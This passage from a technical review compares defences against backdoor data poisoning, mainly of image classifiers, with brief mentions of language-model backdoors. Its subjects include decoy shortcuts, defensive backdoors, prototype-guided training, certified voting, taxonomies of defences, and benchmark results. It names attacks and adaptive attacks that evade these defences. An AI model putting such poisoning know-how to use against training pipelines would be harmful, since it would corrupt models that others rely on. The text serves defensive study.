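The shortcut also picks up some of the real task early on, and the main network needs a chance to learn it. The defender combines the predictions $P_o$ of the main network and $P_h$ of the shortcut as $w_oP_o+w_hP_h$, with weights that depend on their entropies:

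$$w_o=\frac{E(P_o)}{E(P_o)+E(P_h)},\qquad w_h=1-w_o.$$

The less certain branch gets the larger weight. If the shortcut's prediction for an easy airplane image has an entropy of 0.1 and the main network's has an entropy of 0.9, the main network gets a weight of 0.9 and so most of the training signal. Clean accuracy under BadNets was 89.8% with this rule and 82.2% with equal fixed weights. Fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1 kept accuracy at 88.7%, but the attack success rate was 92.3%.

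After training, the defender removes the shortcut. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the ASR averaged 0.4% over ten attacks, and the highest was 1.9%. Average clean accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 94.5% without a defence. On CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images in 100 classes, the ASR was at most 0.04% for five attacks. The method also worked when the attacker poisoned the data used to fine-tune a pretrained network.

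The method reached an ASR of exactly zero against several attacks, which is lower than expected from a clean network. Guo, Pintor and colleagues measured between 1% and 6% on networks trained without poison, since any classifier sometimes mistakes other images for the target class. The main network has probably learnt to avoid the target class when the trigger is present, rather than to ignore the trigger. In one example from the decoy-shortcut paper, the shortcut assigned a poisoned image to "airplane", the target, and the main network assigned it with even greater confidence to "ship", which was also wrong. An attacker might therefore still be able to cause errors without choosing which ones, so the method also needs testing for accuracy on triggered images.

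The shortcut must also be the right size. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 for four designs.

| Attack | One block | Two blocks, no attention | Two blocks, standard | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blend | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| CL | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| WaNet | 81.7% | 81.4% | 1.3% | 80.4% |
| Dynamic | 86.3% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 65.2% |

The shortcut must be strong enough to capture a complicated trigger, but if it is too strong, it becomes confident so quickly that the entropy rule sends the poisoned images to the main network. The rule for choosing the number of blocks worked on the networks tested, but a defender with a new network design can't check it by measuring the ASR, because they don't know the trigger. The defence is also sensitive to the weight on the term that separates the predictions. On traffic signs it failed until this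 weight reached 2, whereas on CIFAR-10 a weight above 1 raised the ASR for SIG.

The experimenters also tested the defence against three adaptive attacks. It reduced the ASR to zero for the attack designed to make the network learn the poison slowly, to 0.01% for the one designed to keep the poison out of the shortcut, and to 1.9% for the one designed to make the poison's representations resemble those of clean images. The attacker tuned each trigger on their own copy of the network, and the effect of this tuning apparently didn't carry over to a new training run. The ten standard attacks don't include Adap-Blend, which slows learning of the backdoor without such tuning.

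### A second network as the trap

In Causality-inspired Backdoor Defence (CBD), which Zhang, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023, the trap is a whole network. As Guo, Pintor and colleagues describe it, the defender first trains an auxiliary network on the poisoned data and stops early, when it should have learnt the backdoor and little else. In their tests, this took five epochs. The defender then trains a second network on the same data while minimising the mutual information between the two. If $R$ is the auxiliary network's representation of an image and $Z$ the second network's, this is

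$$I(Z;R)=\sum_{z,r}p(z,r)\log_2\frac{p(z,r)}{p(z)\,p(r)}.$$

The mutual information between $R$ and $Z$ is zero when knowing $R$ gives no information about $Z$. Suppose $R$ records only whether the chequered square is present, which it is in 10% of the images. If $Z$ records this too, their mutual information is 0.47 bits. The second network can reduce this to zero only by ignoring the square, and it then has to classify images by their other features.

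CBD depends on stopping the auxiliary network at the right time. If that network learns shapes and colours before the trigger, the penalty pushes the second network away from the features it needs. Guo, Pintor and colleagues found that CBD worked against a patch attack and a clean-label attack at 5% poisoning, but did much worse at 0.3% and failed against Adap-Blend. CBD doesn't require the defender to sort the images, but like anti-backdoor learning (ABL), it relies on the network learning the backdoor early.

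### A backdoor planted by the defender

In *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, Wei, Zha and Wu (2024) plant a second backdoor to override the attacker's. The defender adds their own trigger to some training images and changes the labels by a reversible rule. Once the network is in use, the defender adds the same trigger to every input and reverses the rule on the output.

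To see how the mapping works, number the CIFAR-10 classes from 0 to 9 in their usual order: airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck. A simple reversible rule moves each label one place along, and "truck" back to the beginning:

$$h(y)=(y+1)\bmod 10.$$

The network learns to classify a cat image with the defender's trigger as "deer", because $h(3)=4$. When a user submits an ordinary cat image, the defender adds the trigger, the network outputs "deer", and the defender converts this back to "cat".

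Suppose the photograph also contains the attacker's square, which is meant to trigger "airplane". If the defender's backdoor is stronger, the network still predicts "deer" and the user gets "cat". If the attacker's is stronger, the network predicts "airplane", which the mapping turns into "truck". The ASR is low because the user doesn't get the attacker's target, but the answer is still wrong. An attacker who knew the mapping could train the network to predict "car" instead, which the mapping would turn into "airplane". The defender should therefore keep the mapping secret or choose one that prevents this.

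*P2P* (2025) describes a related defence for language models that has such a rule. With $n$ classes, the defence doubles the number of labels, so that label $i$ becomes $i+n$, and considers only the new labels when the model is in use. In the ten-class example, "cat" becomes 13, and the attacker's "airplane", which is still 0, isn't among the permitted answers.

The defensive backdoor doesn't necessarily remove the attacker's, so the defender has to keep adding their own trigger. Accuracy may also fall substantially, because even clean inputs have to pass through the defensive backdoor. In the decoy-shortcut paper's tests on ResNet-18, this defence had an average ASR of 1.5%, but its clean accuracy was 81.7%, almost 13 points below the undefended network's. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) groups it with ABL and confusion training as "proactive" defences, which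 gain performance by assuming a stronger defender.

### Letting a few trusted images guide the training

Guo, Pintor and colleagues propose Prototype-Guided Robust Learning, an active defence that classifies individual images but keeps revising those classifications instead of permanently splitting the data into clean and poisoned sets. The defender first trains the model for five epochs on only ten trusted images per class, then uses the average latent representation of each class as its prototype. Training on the suspect data combines two checks.

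The first check compares labels. The defender gives each image in a batch a provisional label according to the nearest prototype, and trains on the image only if this agrees with the label in the dataset. Early in training, almost all images may lie near the same prototype, so the network would see only one class. To prevent this, the defender spreads the provisional labels roughly evenly across the classes. If $S$ contains the batch's representations and $C$ the prototypes, the defender looks for a table of probabilities $Q$ that solves

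$$\max_Q\;\langle Q,SC^\top\rangle+\epsilon H(Q),$$

where each image's probabilities add up to 1 and each of the $k$ classes receives $n/k$ of the $n$ images. The first term rewards matches between images and similar prototypes, and the entropy $H(Q)$ keeps the assignment from becoming too rigid. Without this step, the defence failed completely against a patch attack, with an ASR of 99% and a clean accuracy of 16%.

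The second check looks for outliers. Every five epochs, the defender gives each training image a score $q$ that is higher the closer its representation lies to a trusted image with the same label. The top 90% of images get a weight of 1. Below that cut-off, $\tau$, the weight is

$$w=2\,\frac{q-q_{\min}}{\tau-q_{\min}}-1,$$

which falls to $-1$ for the lowest score. An image halfway between $q_{\min}$ and $\tau$ has no influence, and the network unlearns images below that point. Unlearning stops once the network no longer gives the image its dataset label.

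Each check catches poison that the other misses. When the network learns a strong trigger early, the provisional labels soon agree with the false ones, but the poisoned images form a separate group that the second check can find. At low poisoning rates, Adap-Blend prevents this separation, but its correctly labelled triggered images also make the network learn the backdoor more slowly, which gives the first check time to work. The table shows the share of poison that each version caught on CIFAR-10. The frequency attack is clean-label and adds a high-frequency pattern to the image.

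| Attack | Poisoning rate | Label check | Outlier check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5% | 1% | 98% | 99% |
| Patch | 0.3% | 5% | 99% | 100% |
| Adap-Blend | 5% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Adap-Blend | 0.3% | 95% | 7% | 86% |
| Frequency | 5% | 0% | 91% | 93% |
| Frequency | 0.3% | 0% | 97% | 93% |

The combined method wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the clean images. Its clean accuracy was above 91% and its ASR below 2% in all six cases. It also brought the ASR to 2% or less for WaNet and two newer image attacks, Combat and Lotus, at 5% poisoning. On ImageNet with a patch, the ASR fell from 97% to 1% and clean accuracy from 67% to 66%.

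With only one trusted image per class, the method still kept the ASR of the patch attack at 1%, though clean accuracy fell to 87%. The method depends more on data augmentation than on the number of trusted images. The defender normally makes six altered copies of each image and takes a majority vote on the provisional label. With a single copy, clean accuracy fell to 67% because the method rejected 31% of the clean images.

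An adaptive attacker has to defeat both checks. Poisoned images with correct labels pass the first, and adding triggered images from other classes makes the second less reliable. But when Guo, Pintor and colleagues used both methods in the frequency attack, its success rate dropped to 2%. They then trained a trigger generator against the defence itself, and this attack succeeded 66% of the time at 5% poisoning.

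The same trigger also succeeded 64% of the time when Guo, Pintor and colleagues applied the defence to unpoisoned data, so the poison contributed almost nothing to its success. They reasonably conclude that the trigger acts more like an adversarial perturbation than a backdoor. The defence therefore didn't let a backdoor in, but its user would still be vulnerable to the attack.

### A guarantee from a vote

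The evidence for all these methods comes from experiments, and a new attack could defeat them. Abbasi and colleagues list provable robustness as a possible aim of a defence. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, provides it by limiting how much of the training any one example can affect.

The defender divides the dataset into separate parts, trains one network on each and has the networks vote on every input. A fixed calculation on each example's content determines its part, so adding one example doesn't move any others. The defender also fixes all the random choices in training, so that each network depends only on its own part. Inserting or removing one training example can then change at most one network, and so at most one vote.

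Suppose class $a$ wins with $n_a$ votes and class $b$ comes second with $n_b$. In the worst case, each changed example moves one vote from $a$ to $b$. After $r$ changes, $a$ has at least $n_a-r$ votes and $b$ has at most $n_b+r$. The winner is certain to stay the same if

$$n_a-r>n_b+r,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r<\frac{n_a-n_b}{2}.$$

Suppose 150 of 250 networks vote for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 40 for other classes. The gap is 90, so "cat" is safe against any 44 insertions or removals of training images. A 45th could produce a tie at 105 votes each, and the tie-breaking rule would then decide the result. The proof holds for every trigger and labelling, and the defender needs no trusted images.

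The guarantee of 44 changes is small compared with real attacks. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker alters 500 CIFAR-10 images. Each alteration counts as two changes because it removes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different part. The guarantee therefore covers only 22 altered images, fewer than the 25 that the *Narcissus* attack needs. Covering all 500 would require a gap of more than 2,000 votes. Even with a unanimous vote, the defender would need more than 2,000 networks, each trained on about 25 images, and such networks could hardly recognise anything. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against only nine inserted images.

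The certificate is a lower bound, so the vote may well survive more poisoned examples than the certified number. The proof assumes that every changed example flips a vote, but 500 poisoned images spread over 250 parts would give each network only two on average, which may be too few to plant a backdoor in most of the networks.

For an input with a trigger, the certificate guarantees only that the networks give the same answer they would have given if trained on the unpoisoned data. That answer can still be wrong. If a sticker covers so much of a stop sign that networks trained on clean data would read it as a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees the same misreading from networks trained on the poisoned data.

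## Is the line between active and passive defence a real one?

Guo, Pintor and colleagues define passive defences by how they find the poison and active ones by the clean model they produce, so a single defence can fit both definitions. For example, they count Victim and Beneficiary (V&B, 2023) as active. But *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes V&B as using a backdoored model to identify suspicious examples and then training a clean model on the benign ones, which is how a passive defence works.

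Guo, Pintor and colleagues prefer active defences because these may keep the backdoor out of the model. The table compares six defences on this and three related points.

| Defence | Usual label | Trains a backdoored model? | Discards suspects? | Restarts training? | Ends with ordinary training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Passive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confusion training | Active | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
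| HARVEY | Active | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A-ABL | Active | Yes, to split the data | Yes | Yes | No, adversarial |
| ABL | Active | Yes, then unlearns the backdoor | No | No | No |
| DBD | Active | Not on purpose | No, reuses them without labels | No | No |

The first three rows differ only in the label. Only DBD is meant to avoid producing a backdoored model at all, but in several tests it still produced one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ABL can identify poisoned images only after the network has learnt them.

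ABL may even be worse than a passive defence in this respect, because a repaired network can easily regain its backdoor if the repair barely moved the parameters. ABL unlearns the backdoor at a thousandth of the initial learning rate, so the network's parameters may not move far. A defender who filters the data and retrains from scratch avoids this problem if the filter removes enough of the poison.

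### The same words with different meanings

*DLP* draws the line elsewhere. It uses "passive" for every defence that has to wait for a trained model, including repairs, and "active" for a training process with separate stages for learning, unlearning and fine-tuning. The learning stage is ordinary training on all the poisoned data, and by the end of it the network has learnt the backdoor too well.

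*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) calls filtering a "proactive" defence because the defender removes the poison before training begins. But its filter looks for abnormal activations in all the hidden layers of a network, so the defender must already have trained a network. "Before training" can therefore only mean before the final training run, and Guo, Pintor and colleagues would call this filter passive.

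*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes filtering as "reactive" and uses "proactive" for methods that make a model robust in advance. Abad and colleagues use "reactive" for defences applied to a finished network, and recommend more research on "proactive" defences, meaning those that act before or during training.

| Source | Filtering the training set | Changing the training | Repairing a finished network |
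|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, Pintor and colleagues | Passive | Active | Neither |
| *DLP* | Passive | Active | Passive |
| Hou and colleagues | Proactive | Poison suppression | Backdoor mitigation |
| *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* | Reactive | Proactive | Reactive |
| Abad and colleagues | Proactive | Proactive | Reactive |

Classifying defences by technique doesn't answer the question either. In their 2025 paper on HARVEY, Zhao and Wressnegger list ABL under unlearning, CBD under suppression, and only DBD, D-ST and HARVEY under data splitting. In slides for their 2026 paper, they list ABL and CBD under dataset splitting as well. Hou and colleagues place ASD under both filtering and poison suppression.

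### A model or a list of suspects

One argument for the distinction is that an active defence produces a usable network, whereas a passive one produces only a list of suspected examples. *DLP* criticises detectors on this ground, since finding the poisoned examples does not remove the backdoor from a model that has already learnt it. But the defender can delete the suspected examples and train again, as Tran and colleagues did with Spectral Signatures. HARVEY produces its clean network in the same way.

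The remaining objection is that the extra run takes more computation. *DLP* points out that a passive defender has already wasted a lot of computation by the time they find the attack. This is a fair point in favour of ABL, which takes little longer than ordinary training. It doesn't hold for active defences in general, because HARVEY takes about as long as two ordinary runs. In tests by Guo, Pintor and colleagues, ordinary training took 3.8 hours and confusion training took 5.5. ASD took 8.4 hours and DBD took 9.2, even though neither restarts training.

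Unlike a clean network, a list also lets the defender trace malicious examples to their source, as Hou and colleagues note. The owner of a scraped dataset could then drop the website that supplied them. ABL's 500 isolated images might be enough to identify one source, but at 10% poisoning they are at most a tenth of the poisoned images, so they could miss other sources.

### A small sample or nearly all of the poison

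Active and passive defences may also differ in how much poison the defender has to find. ABL needs only a small, pure sample of the poison, whereas a filter must find nearly all of it.

This difference is real, but it is between defences that unlearn poisoned samples and defences that discard them, and some active defences discard them. HARVEY is one, so it has to find nearly all the poison, as Spectral Signatures does. A passive detector can also supply the sample for unlearning. Li and colleagues used Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures to select the most suspicious 1% of CIFAR-10. For the BadNets and Trojan attacks, most of the selected images were poisoned, but both detectors did poorly on Blend, Dynamic, SIG and CL. ABL's own isolation method had the highest average precision, and Li and colleagues say that other detectors could replace it.

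A small, pure sample of poisoned images can be as hard to get as a complete one. Guo, Pintor and colleagues tested ABL's isolation against a patch attack. At 5% poisoning, it flagged 95% of the poisoned images and about 1% of the clean ones. At 0.3%, it flagged only 2% of the poisoned images and 5% of the clean ones, or about three poisoned images among 2,500. A random selection of 2,500 images would have included seven or eight.

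*Setting the Trap* (2023) reports a similar failure for pretrained language models, which learn the real task before the backdoor because the task is easier for them. Fewer than 20% of the examples that ABL isolated were poisoned, and the attack success rate (ASR) was still high after unlearning.

An attacker can also disrupt the isolation by using more than one target class. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025), the loss on poisoned examples fell rapidly only when the attack had a single target. With ten targets, their loss was higher than the loss on clean examples.

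Passive defences have much the same weakness. Hou and colleagues argue that the leading filters, like ABL, rely on the trigger being easier to learn than the real task. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and WaNet. With one target class, the ASR approached 100% within the first ten epochs. When the target for each class was the next class, or when the attacker assigned wrong labels at random, the ASR stayed below the clean accuracy. A defender therefore can't judge from the label "active" or "passive" whether a method can cope with such attacks.

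### Unlearning compared with retraining

Li and colleagues directly compared unlearning the suspects with discarding them and retraining. They used BadNets on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning and selected the suspects with ABL's isolation step. The table also includes some of the other treatments they tried. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Treatment of the suspects | 1% isolated | 20% isolated |
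|---|---|---|
| Shuffle their labels | 82.8% / 100% | 83.8% / 30.2% |
| Relabel them with a network trained on the rest | 83.9% / 100% | 84.4% / 21.3% |
| Discard them and fine-tune the last layer | 67.3% / 100% | 77.7% / 22.3% |
| Discard them and retrain from scratch | 85.2% / 100% | 86.0% / 11.2% |
| Unlearn them, as in ABL | 86.1% / 3.0% | 86.1% / 3.0% |

In the comparison at 20%, retraining gave an ASR of 11.21% and a clean accuracy of 86.02%, while unlearning gave 3.04% and 86.11%. These figures favour unlearning, but the comparison probably isn't like for like, because ABL's figures at 20% match its figures at 1% to the second decimal place. They also match the main results, for which Li and colleagues isolated 1%.

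Two separate runs are unlikely to agree so exactly. The 20% set contains 10,000 images, at most 5,000 of them poisoned, so the network would have to unlearn at least 5,000 clean images. Li and colleagues found that isolating more images lowers both the ASR and the clean accuracy. Most likely, the ABL result is repeated from the 1% setting, and only the other methods used 20%.

If so, each column favours unlearning. At 1%, retraining can't work because most of the poison remains in the dataset. At 20%, the comparison is fairer to retraining, but the figures for unlearning come from the setting that suits unlearning. Among the methods that used the larger set, discarding and retraining had the lowest ASR and the highest clean accuracy. BadNets is one of the easiest attacks to isolate, so the result may not hold for other attacks.

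HARVEY shows how well retraining can work with a better detector. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests of BadNets on a ResNet-18, it nearly matched ABL's ASR and had higher clean accuracy (93.3% against 90.7%). However, the two defences choose their suspect samples differently, so these figures don't isolate the effect of unlearning. A test that did would need to give both methods the same suspect samples and compare them at several isolation rates.

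### Keeping the suspects

An active defender can also keep training the model on the suspicious samples. DBD and ASD use them without their labels, and *DLP* ends with a similar stage. That stage uses the labels of only a small group of images that look clean, because ordinary fine-tuning on all the labels could reintroduce the backdoor.

Zhao and Wressnegger measured how much reusing the suspect images helps by running HARVEY's final stage in two ways on the same split. One network trained only on the images judged clean, and the other also used the suspects without labels. Averaged over four attacks, reusing the suspects reduced the attack success rate from 0.8% to 0.2% and clean accuracy from 93.3% to 92.9%, but the final training took six times as long. They concluded that the small gain in protection wasn't worth the time.

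Reusing suspect images matters more when the split is crude, because more of them are clean, and when the defender has few clean images to spare. DBD sets aside half the dataset, and discarding that half would leave only 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for training. HARVEY discards far fewer images, so it loses less by not reusing them.

Passive defenders can keep suspects too, as Chen, Carvalho and colleagues did when they corrected the labels after Activation Clustering.

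### Who controls the final training run?

Active defences are also said to require more control over training. Most passive defences also need some control, because the defender has to train a network to find the poison. Hou and colleagues, for example, assume full control of training for their filter. But the defender needs that control only while looking for the poison. Someone else can then train the final network normally on the cleaned data.

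ABL, DBD and A-ABL don't allow this, because they protect the network through the way it trains. But unlike a filter, they can tolerate poison that remains in the data. A-ABL, for example, stopped the Blend attack even though its split had removed almost none of the poison.

Active and passive defences therefore differ in kind by whether the final network comes from ordinary training on cleaned data or from a training procedure that itself resists the poison. By this test, HARVEY and confusion training belong with Spectral Signatures, though they are usually called "active". The other differences, such as how long the defence takes and how much clean data it wastes, are mostly matters of degree.

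The firm that uses a closed fine-tuning service can't run ABL there, but it could run HARVEY on its own computers and upload only the images that HARVEY keeps.

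## How do the defences compare when they are tested side by side?

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own defences in settings they chose. Abad and colleagues read 183 papers to see how researchers usually run such tests, then ran defences from every level against the same attacks on the same networks. Many defences did much worse than their inventors had reported. Harder datasets and the study's design each explain part of the gap.

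### How the 183 papers test their defences

The papers date from 2018 to 2025, and almost all appeared at nine leading conferences on security or AI. Nearly 60% of the defences act after training, on the trained network or its inputs, and 33% act during training. Defences that act before training or combine several stages are rare.

Researchers tested 73% of the defences on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, but only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, are the most common attacks. About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker. The share is 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences.

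Many papers leave out one of the two basic scores. At security conferences, about 80% report the attack success rate (ASR) and 39% report clean accuracy. At AI conferences, the shares are 65% and 48%. Some of these omissions are justified, since a detector that only checks whether a network has a backdoor doesn't change the network's accuracy. Only about 5% of the papers report running times, an omission that is harder to excuse.

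### The common test

Abad and colleagues used the MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K datasets. They trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. The attacks were BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor. AdvDoor's trigger is a single faint pattern that pushes almost any image towards the target class.

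The tests used training sets with 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the data poisoned. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, or about an hour and a half each.

On CIFAR-100, the undefended baseline networks averaged 79.9% clean accuracy without poison. Under attack, clean accuracy averaged about 75% and the ASR about 74%. The ASR was about 98% for BadNets and AdvDoor but only 43% for WaNet, so a defence that leaves WaNet's ASR at 40% has barely reduced it.

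The table gives results on CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and architectures. In Proactive Defensive Backdoor (PDB), the defender plants a second backdoor. I-BAU repairs a network by making it unlearn adversarial examples, and BadExpert detects triggered inputs at run time. Incompatibility Clustering searches the training set for poisoned examples. The last two columns show clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR).

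| Defence | Type | Clean accuracy, no poison | 1% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | Active | 71.6% | 64.8% / 36.7% | 60.5% / 20.7% |
| Trap and Replace | Active | 55.3% | 55.2% / 18.1% | 48.4% / 17.5% |
| CBD | Active | 44.1% | 59.9% / 46.0% | 40.6% / 37.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | Passive | 69.1% | 57.9% / 63.5% | 46.5% / 95.3% |
| Incompatibility Clustering | Filter | 69.2% | 68.5% / 65.7% | 63.9% / 95.1% |
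| Meta-Sift | Selects clean data | 12.6% | 12.3% / 22.7% | 9.1% / 68.3% |
| NAD | Model-level repair | 68.3% | 64.5% / 33.2% | 62.1% / 25.0% |
| I-BAU | Model-level repair | 39.6% | 40.2% / 24.6% | 38.2% / 26.2% |
| Scale-Up | Sample-level | 62.4% | 63.2% / 62.4% | 55.5% / 84.3% |
| BadExpert | Sample-level | 82.4% | 82.1% / 73.9% | 80.1% / 98.7% |

PDB, an active defence, and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which repairs trained networks, have the best overall balance. They were also the best on MNIST, where PDB kept clean accuracy near 99% and the attack success rate below 10%.

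The average ASR for PDB and NAD on CIFAR-100 falls as the poisoning rate rises, probably because the higher rates exclude *Narcissus*. This attack alters only images of the target class, which makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, so it can't be run at 5% or 20%. PDB's average falls from 36.7% over five attacks at 1% poison to 22.0% over four at 5%. If every attack counts equally and the other four had the same ASR at both rates, *Narcissus* must have succeeded about 95% of the time at 1%. The same calculation gives 84% for NAD. These estimates fit the breakdown by trigger, in which both defences cut the ASR for simple patches and overlays to 1% or less but didn't stop *Narcissus*. Trap and Replace handled that attack better, with an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%.

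Abad and colleagues write that Spectral Signatures and Scale-Up often preserve clean accuracy while leaving the ASR high. The ASR clearly does stay high, but the claim about clean accuracy is generous. At 1% poison, clean accuracy with Spectral Signatures was about 17 percentage points below the undefended average.

The number of classes may explain why Spectral Signatures does so badly. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, and a dirty-label attack adds 500 poisoned images to the target class at a 1% poisoning rate and 10,000 at 20%. The method relies on poisoned images being a minority within their class, so at the higher rates the clean images are the outliers. Even at 0.5%, or 250 poisoned images, the usual rule of deleting 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned images from each class would remove 375 of the 500 images in every clean class.

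Scale-Up screens inputs without changing the network, so it loses accuracy for a different reason. Its accuracy on unpoisoned data fell from 79.9% to 62.4%, presumably because it rejected about a fifth of the images the network would have classified correctly.

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) had a clean accuracy of 79.9% without poison, 64.0% with 1% of the data poisoned and 17.9% with 20% poisoned. The poisoning rate alone can't explain this drop, because ABL kept most of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its inventors' tests even when half the data was poisoned. One possible cause is the unlearning step, which has no limit on how far it raises the loss and may have raised it too far with settings chosen for another dataset. On unpoisoned data, ABL should have unlearnt 500 clean images but lost no accuracy, so the unlearning may have had little or no effect in those runs.

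### What happened on ImageNet-1K

Only the BadNets, Blend and WaNet attacks worked on undefended ImageNet-1K networks. Their ASR averaged about 74%, and clean accuracy was about 71%. The next table shows results for the defended networks at a 1% poisoning rate. Reback is another active defence.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| BadExpert | 76.8% | 57.3% |
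| CBD | 32.7% | 27.8% |
| Scale-Up | 19.6% | 84.7% |
| Spectral Signatures | 16.0% | 84.6% |
| Trap and Replace | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| ABL | 0.1% | 0% |
| NAD | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Reback | 0.1% | 57.1% |

Meta-Sift is the only defence that combines a low ASR with usable accuracy. PDB and NAD led on CIFAR-100, but here PDB has no result because it didn't finish within the time limit, and NAD ruined the network.

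A network that gives every image the same label gets 0.1% accuracy on a thousand classes. Its ASR is 100% if that label is the target and zero if it isn't. The averages seem to reflect how often the label was the target, since 57.1% is four in seven and NAD's 42.9% at 0.5% poison is three in seven. NAD had an ASR of 50% on unpoisoned data. These figures show that the training or repair failed, which a user would notice at once, but they contain no information about backdoors.

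### Meta-Sift

*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports that many defences perform worse if poison gets into the clean set they start from. Because trusted clean data is scarce, the paper proposes Meta-Sift, which tries to select a clean set from the suspect data itself.

Like ASD, it treats low-loss images as clean, on the premise that a network trained only on clean data has a high loss on poisoned examples. This premise is weaker for clean-label attacks, since an airplane image with a faint pattern and its correct label is less likely to produce a high loss.

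Meta-Sift needs only two passes through the dataset, which take minutes. It can identify about 5% of the data as clean with high confidence. According to *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset*, existing defences did as well with this subset as with randomly chosen clean images, and sometimes better.

Meta-Sift was meant to supply other defences with clean data, so treating it as a complete defence changes the task. On CIFAR-100, 5% of the training set is 2,500 images, or 25 per class, which may be too few to train on. That would explain the accuracy of 12.6%. The ASR on CIFAR-100 rose from 8.3% at 0.5% poison to 68.3% at 20%, so the selected images probably included poisoned ones at the higher rates.

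On ImageNet-1K, 5% is about 64 images per class, and no ordinary network could reach 71% accuracy across a thousand classes by training on those images alone. The networks had probably already been pretrained. The vision transformer's 91% on CIFAR-100 almost certainly required training on a larger dataset first. If the ImageNet networks also started from published weights, they could classify ImageNet before Meta-Sift selected anything, and a little training on clean images would have preserved that ability. The result would still help someone who starts from a trustworthy network, but not someone who trains from scratch on scraped images.

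### Detectors, running times and repeated runs

In a separate case study, Abad and colleagues poisoned ten networks and tested three methods for detecting a backdoor in a finished network: Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN. Unicorn reconstructs a wider range of triggers than Neural Cleanse, and BAN looks for backdoors by disturbing the network's neurons. The detectors caught BadNets and AdvDoor on several architectures but missed *Narcissus* even when that attack had succeeded. They worked slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other architectures, perhaps because researchers develop most detectors on networks of that family.

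A test on ten networks can reveal a consistent failure, but it is too small to measure a detector's reliability. A detector that catches three quarters of all backdoored networks would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. A firm that screens many downloads needs to know both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and the case study can't show the latter because it describes only poisoned networks.

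PDB, Incompatibility Clustering and AIBD (which the review classes as a post-training defence) also didn't finish within ten hours in some settings, and none of the three has results for ImageNet-1K. Some runs failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Spectral Signatures, CBD and Reback took about the same time with and without a backdoor, whereas some other defences were slower without one. Most datasets are probably clean, so an owner would usually face the running time without a backdoor.

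Abad and colleagues repeated one test ten times for each defence, using BadNets at 0.5% on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, to measure the variation between runs. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A single low ASR could be due to chance, and the difference of a few points between PDB and NAD is too small to rank them.

*BackdoorBench* also reports large fluctuations in results when the same attack is repeated, because the poisoned images are usually chosen at random. The choice of images matters more when 1% of the training images are poisoned than when 10% are. A defence may therefore look good only because the images chosen for that run made the attack weak.

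*BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks in federated learning, reports that bugs in the official code of several attacks inflated their published success rates. Re-running published code, as Abad and colleagues did, tests whether a method works in other settings, but it can also repeat errors in that code.

### How much weight can the study bear?

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code. They argue that this is the only fair and realistic choice, but acknowledge that it probably underestimates several methods. Their argument holds for the ASR, since a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tune for it. But a defender can measure clean accuracy, and would change the learning rate and try again if the network scored 0.1%. The collapses on ImageNet-1K therefore show only that the default settings don't transfer, and the methods may still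 work there with other settings.

Published results support this reading. Confusion training and the prototype-guided defence of Guo, Pintor and colleagues, neither of which was in the comparison, both stopped attacks on ImageNet and kept usable accuracy. These results come from the methods' inventors, who presumably chose their settings carefully, so they show what is possible rather than what a typical user would get.

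To measure how well the defaults transfer, Abad and colleagues introduce the Mean Absolute Difference Score. For each experiment $e$, they take a defence's ASR on each dataset $i$, written $a_{e,i}$, and its average $\mu_e$ over the $|D|$ datasets. With $E$ experiments, the score is

$$\mathrm{MADS}=\frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left|a_{e,i}-\mu_e\right|.$$

If a defence leaves an ASR of 10%, 30% and 80% on the three datasets, the average is 40% and the score is about 27 points. Most defences varied a lot between datasets, and only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had scores near zero. The first two lost most or all of their accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and PDB had no results there. The score measures only consistency, so a defence that left the ASR at 95% on every dataset would get the best possible score, zero.

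The averages in the main tables also combine attacks that succeed 98% of the time with others that succeed less than half the time. They leave out failed runs, so the averages for two defences in the same table may cover different sets of networks. BadExpert's clean accuracy is higher than the undefended average on both datasets. BadExpert only rejects inputs, which can't raise accuracy if rejected images count as errors, so either the set of networks or the way of counting must differ.

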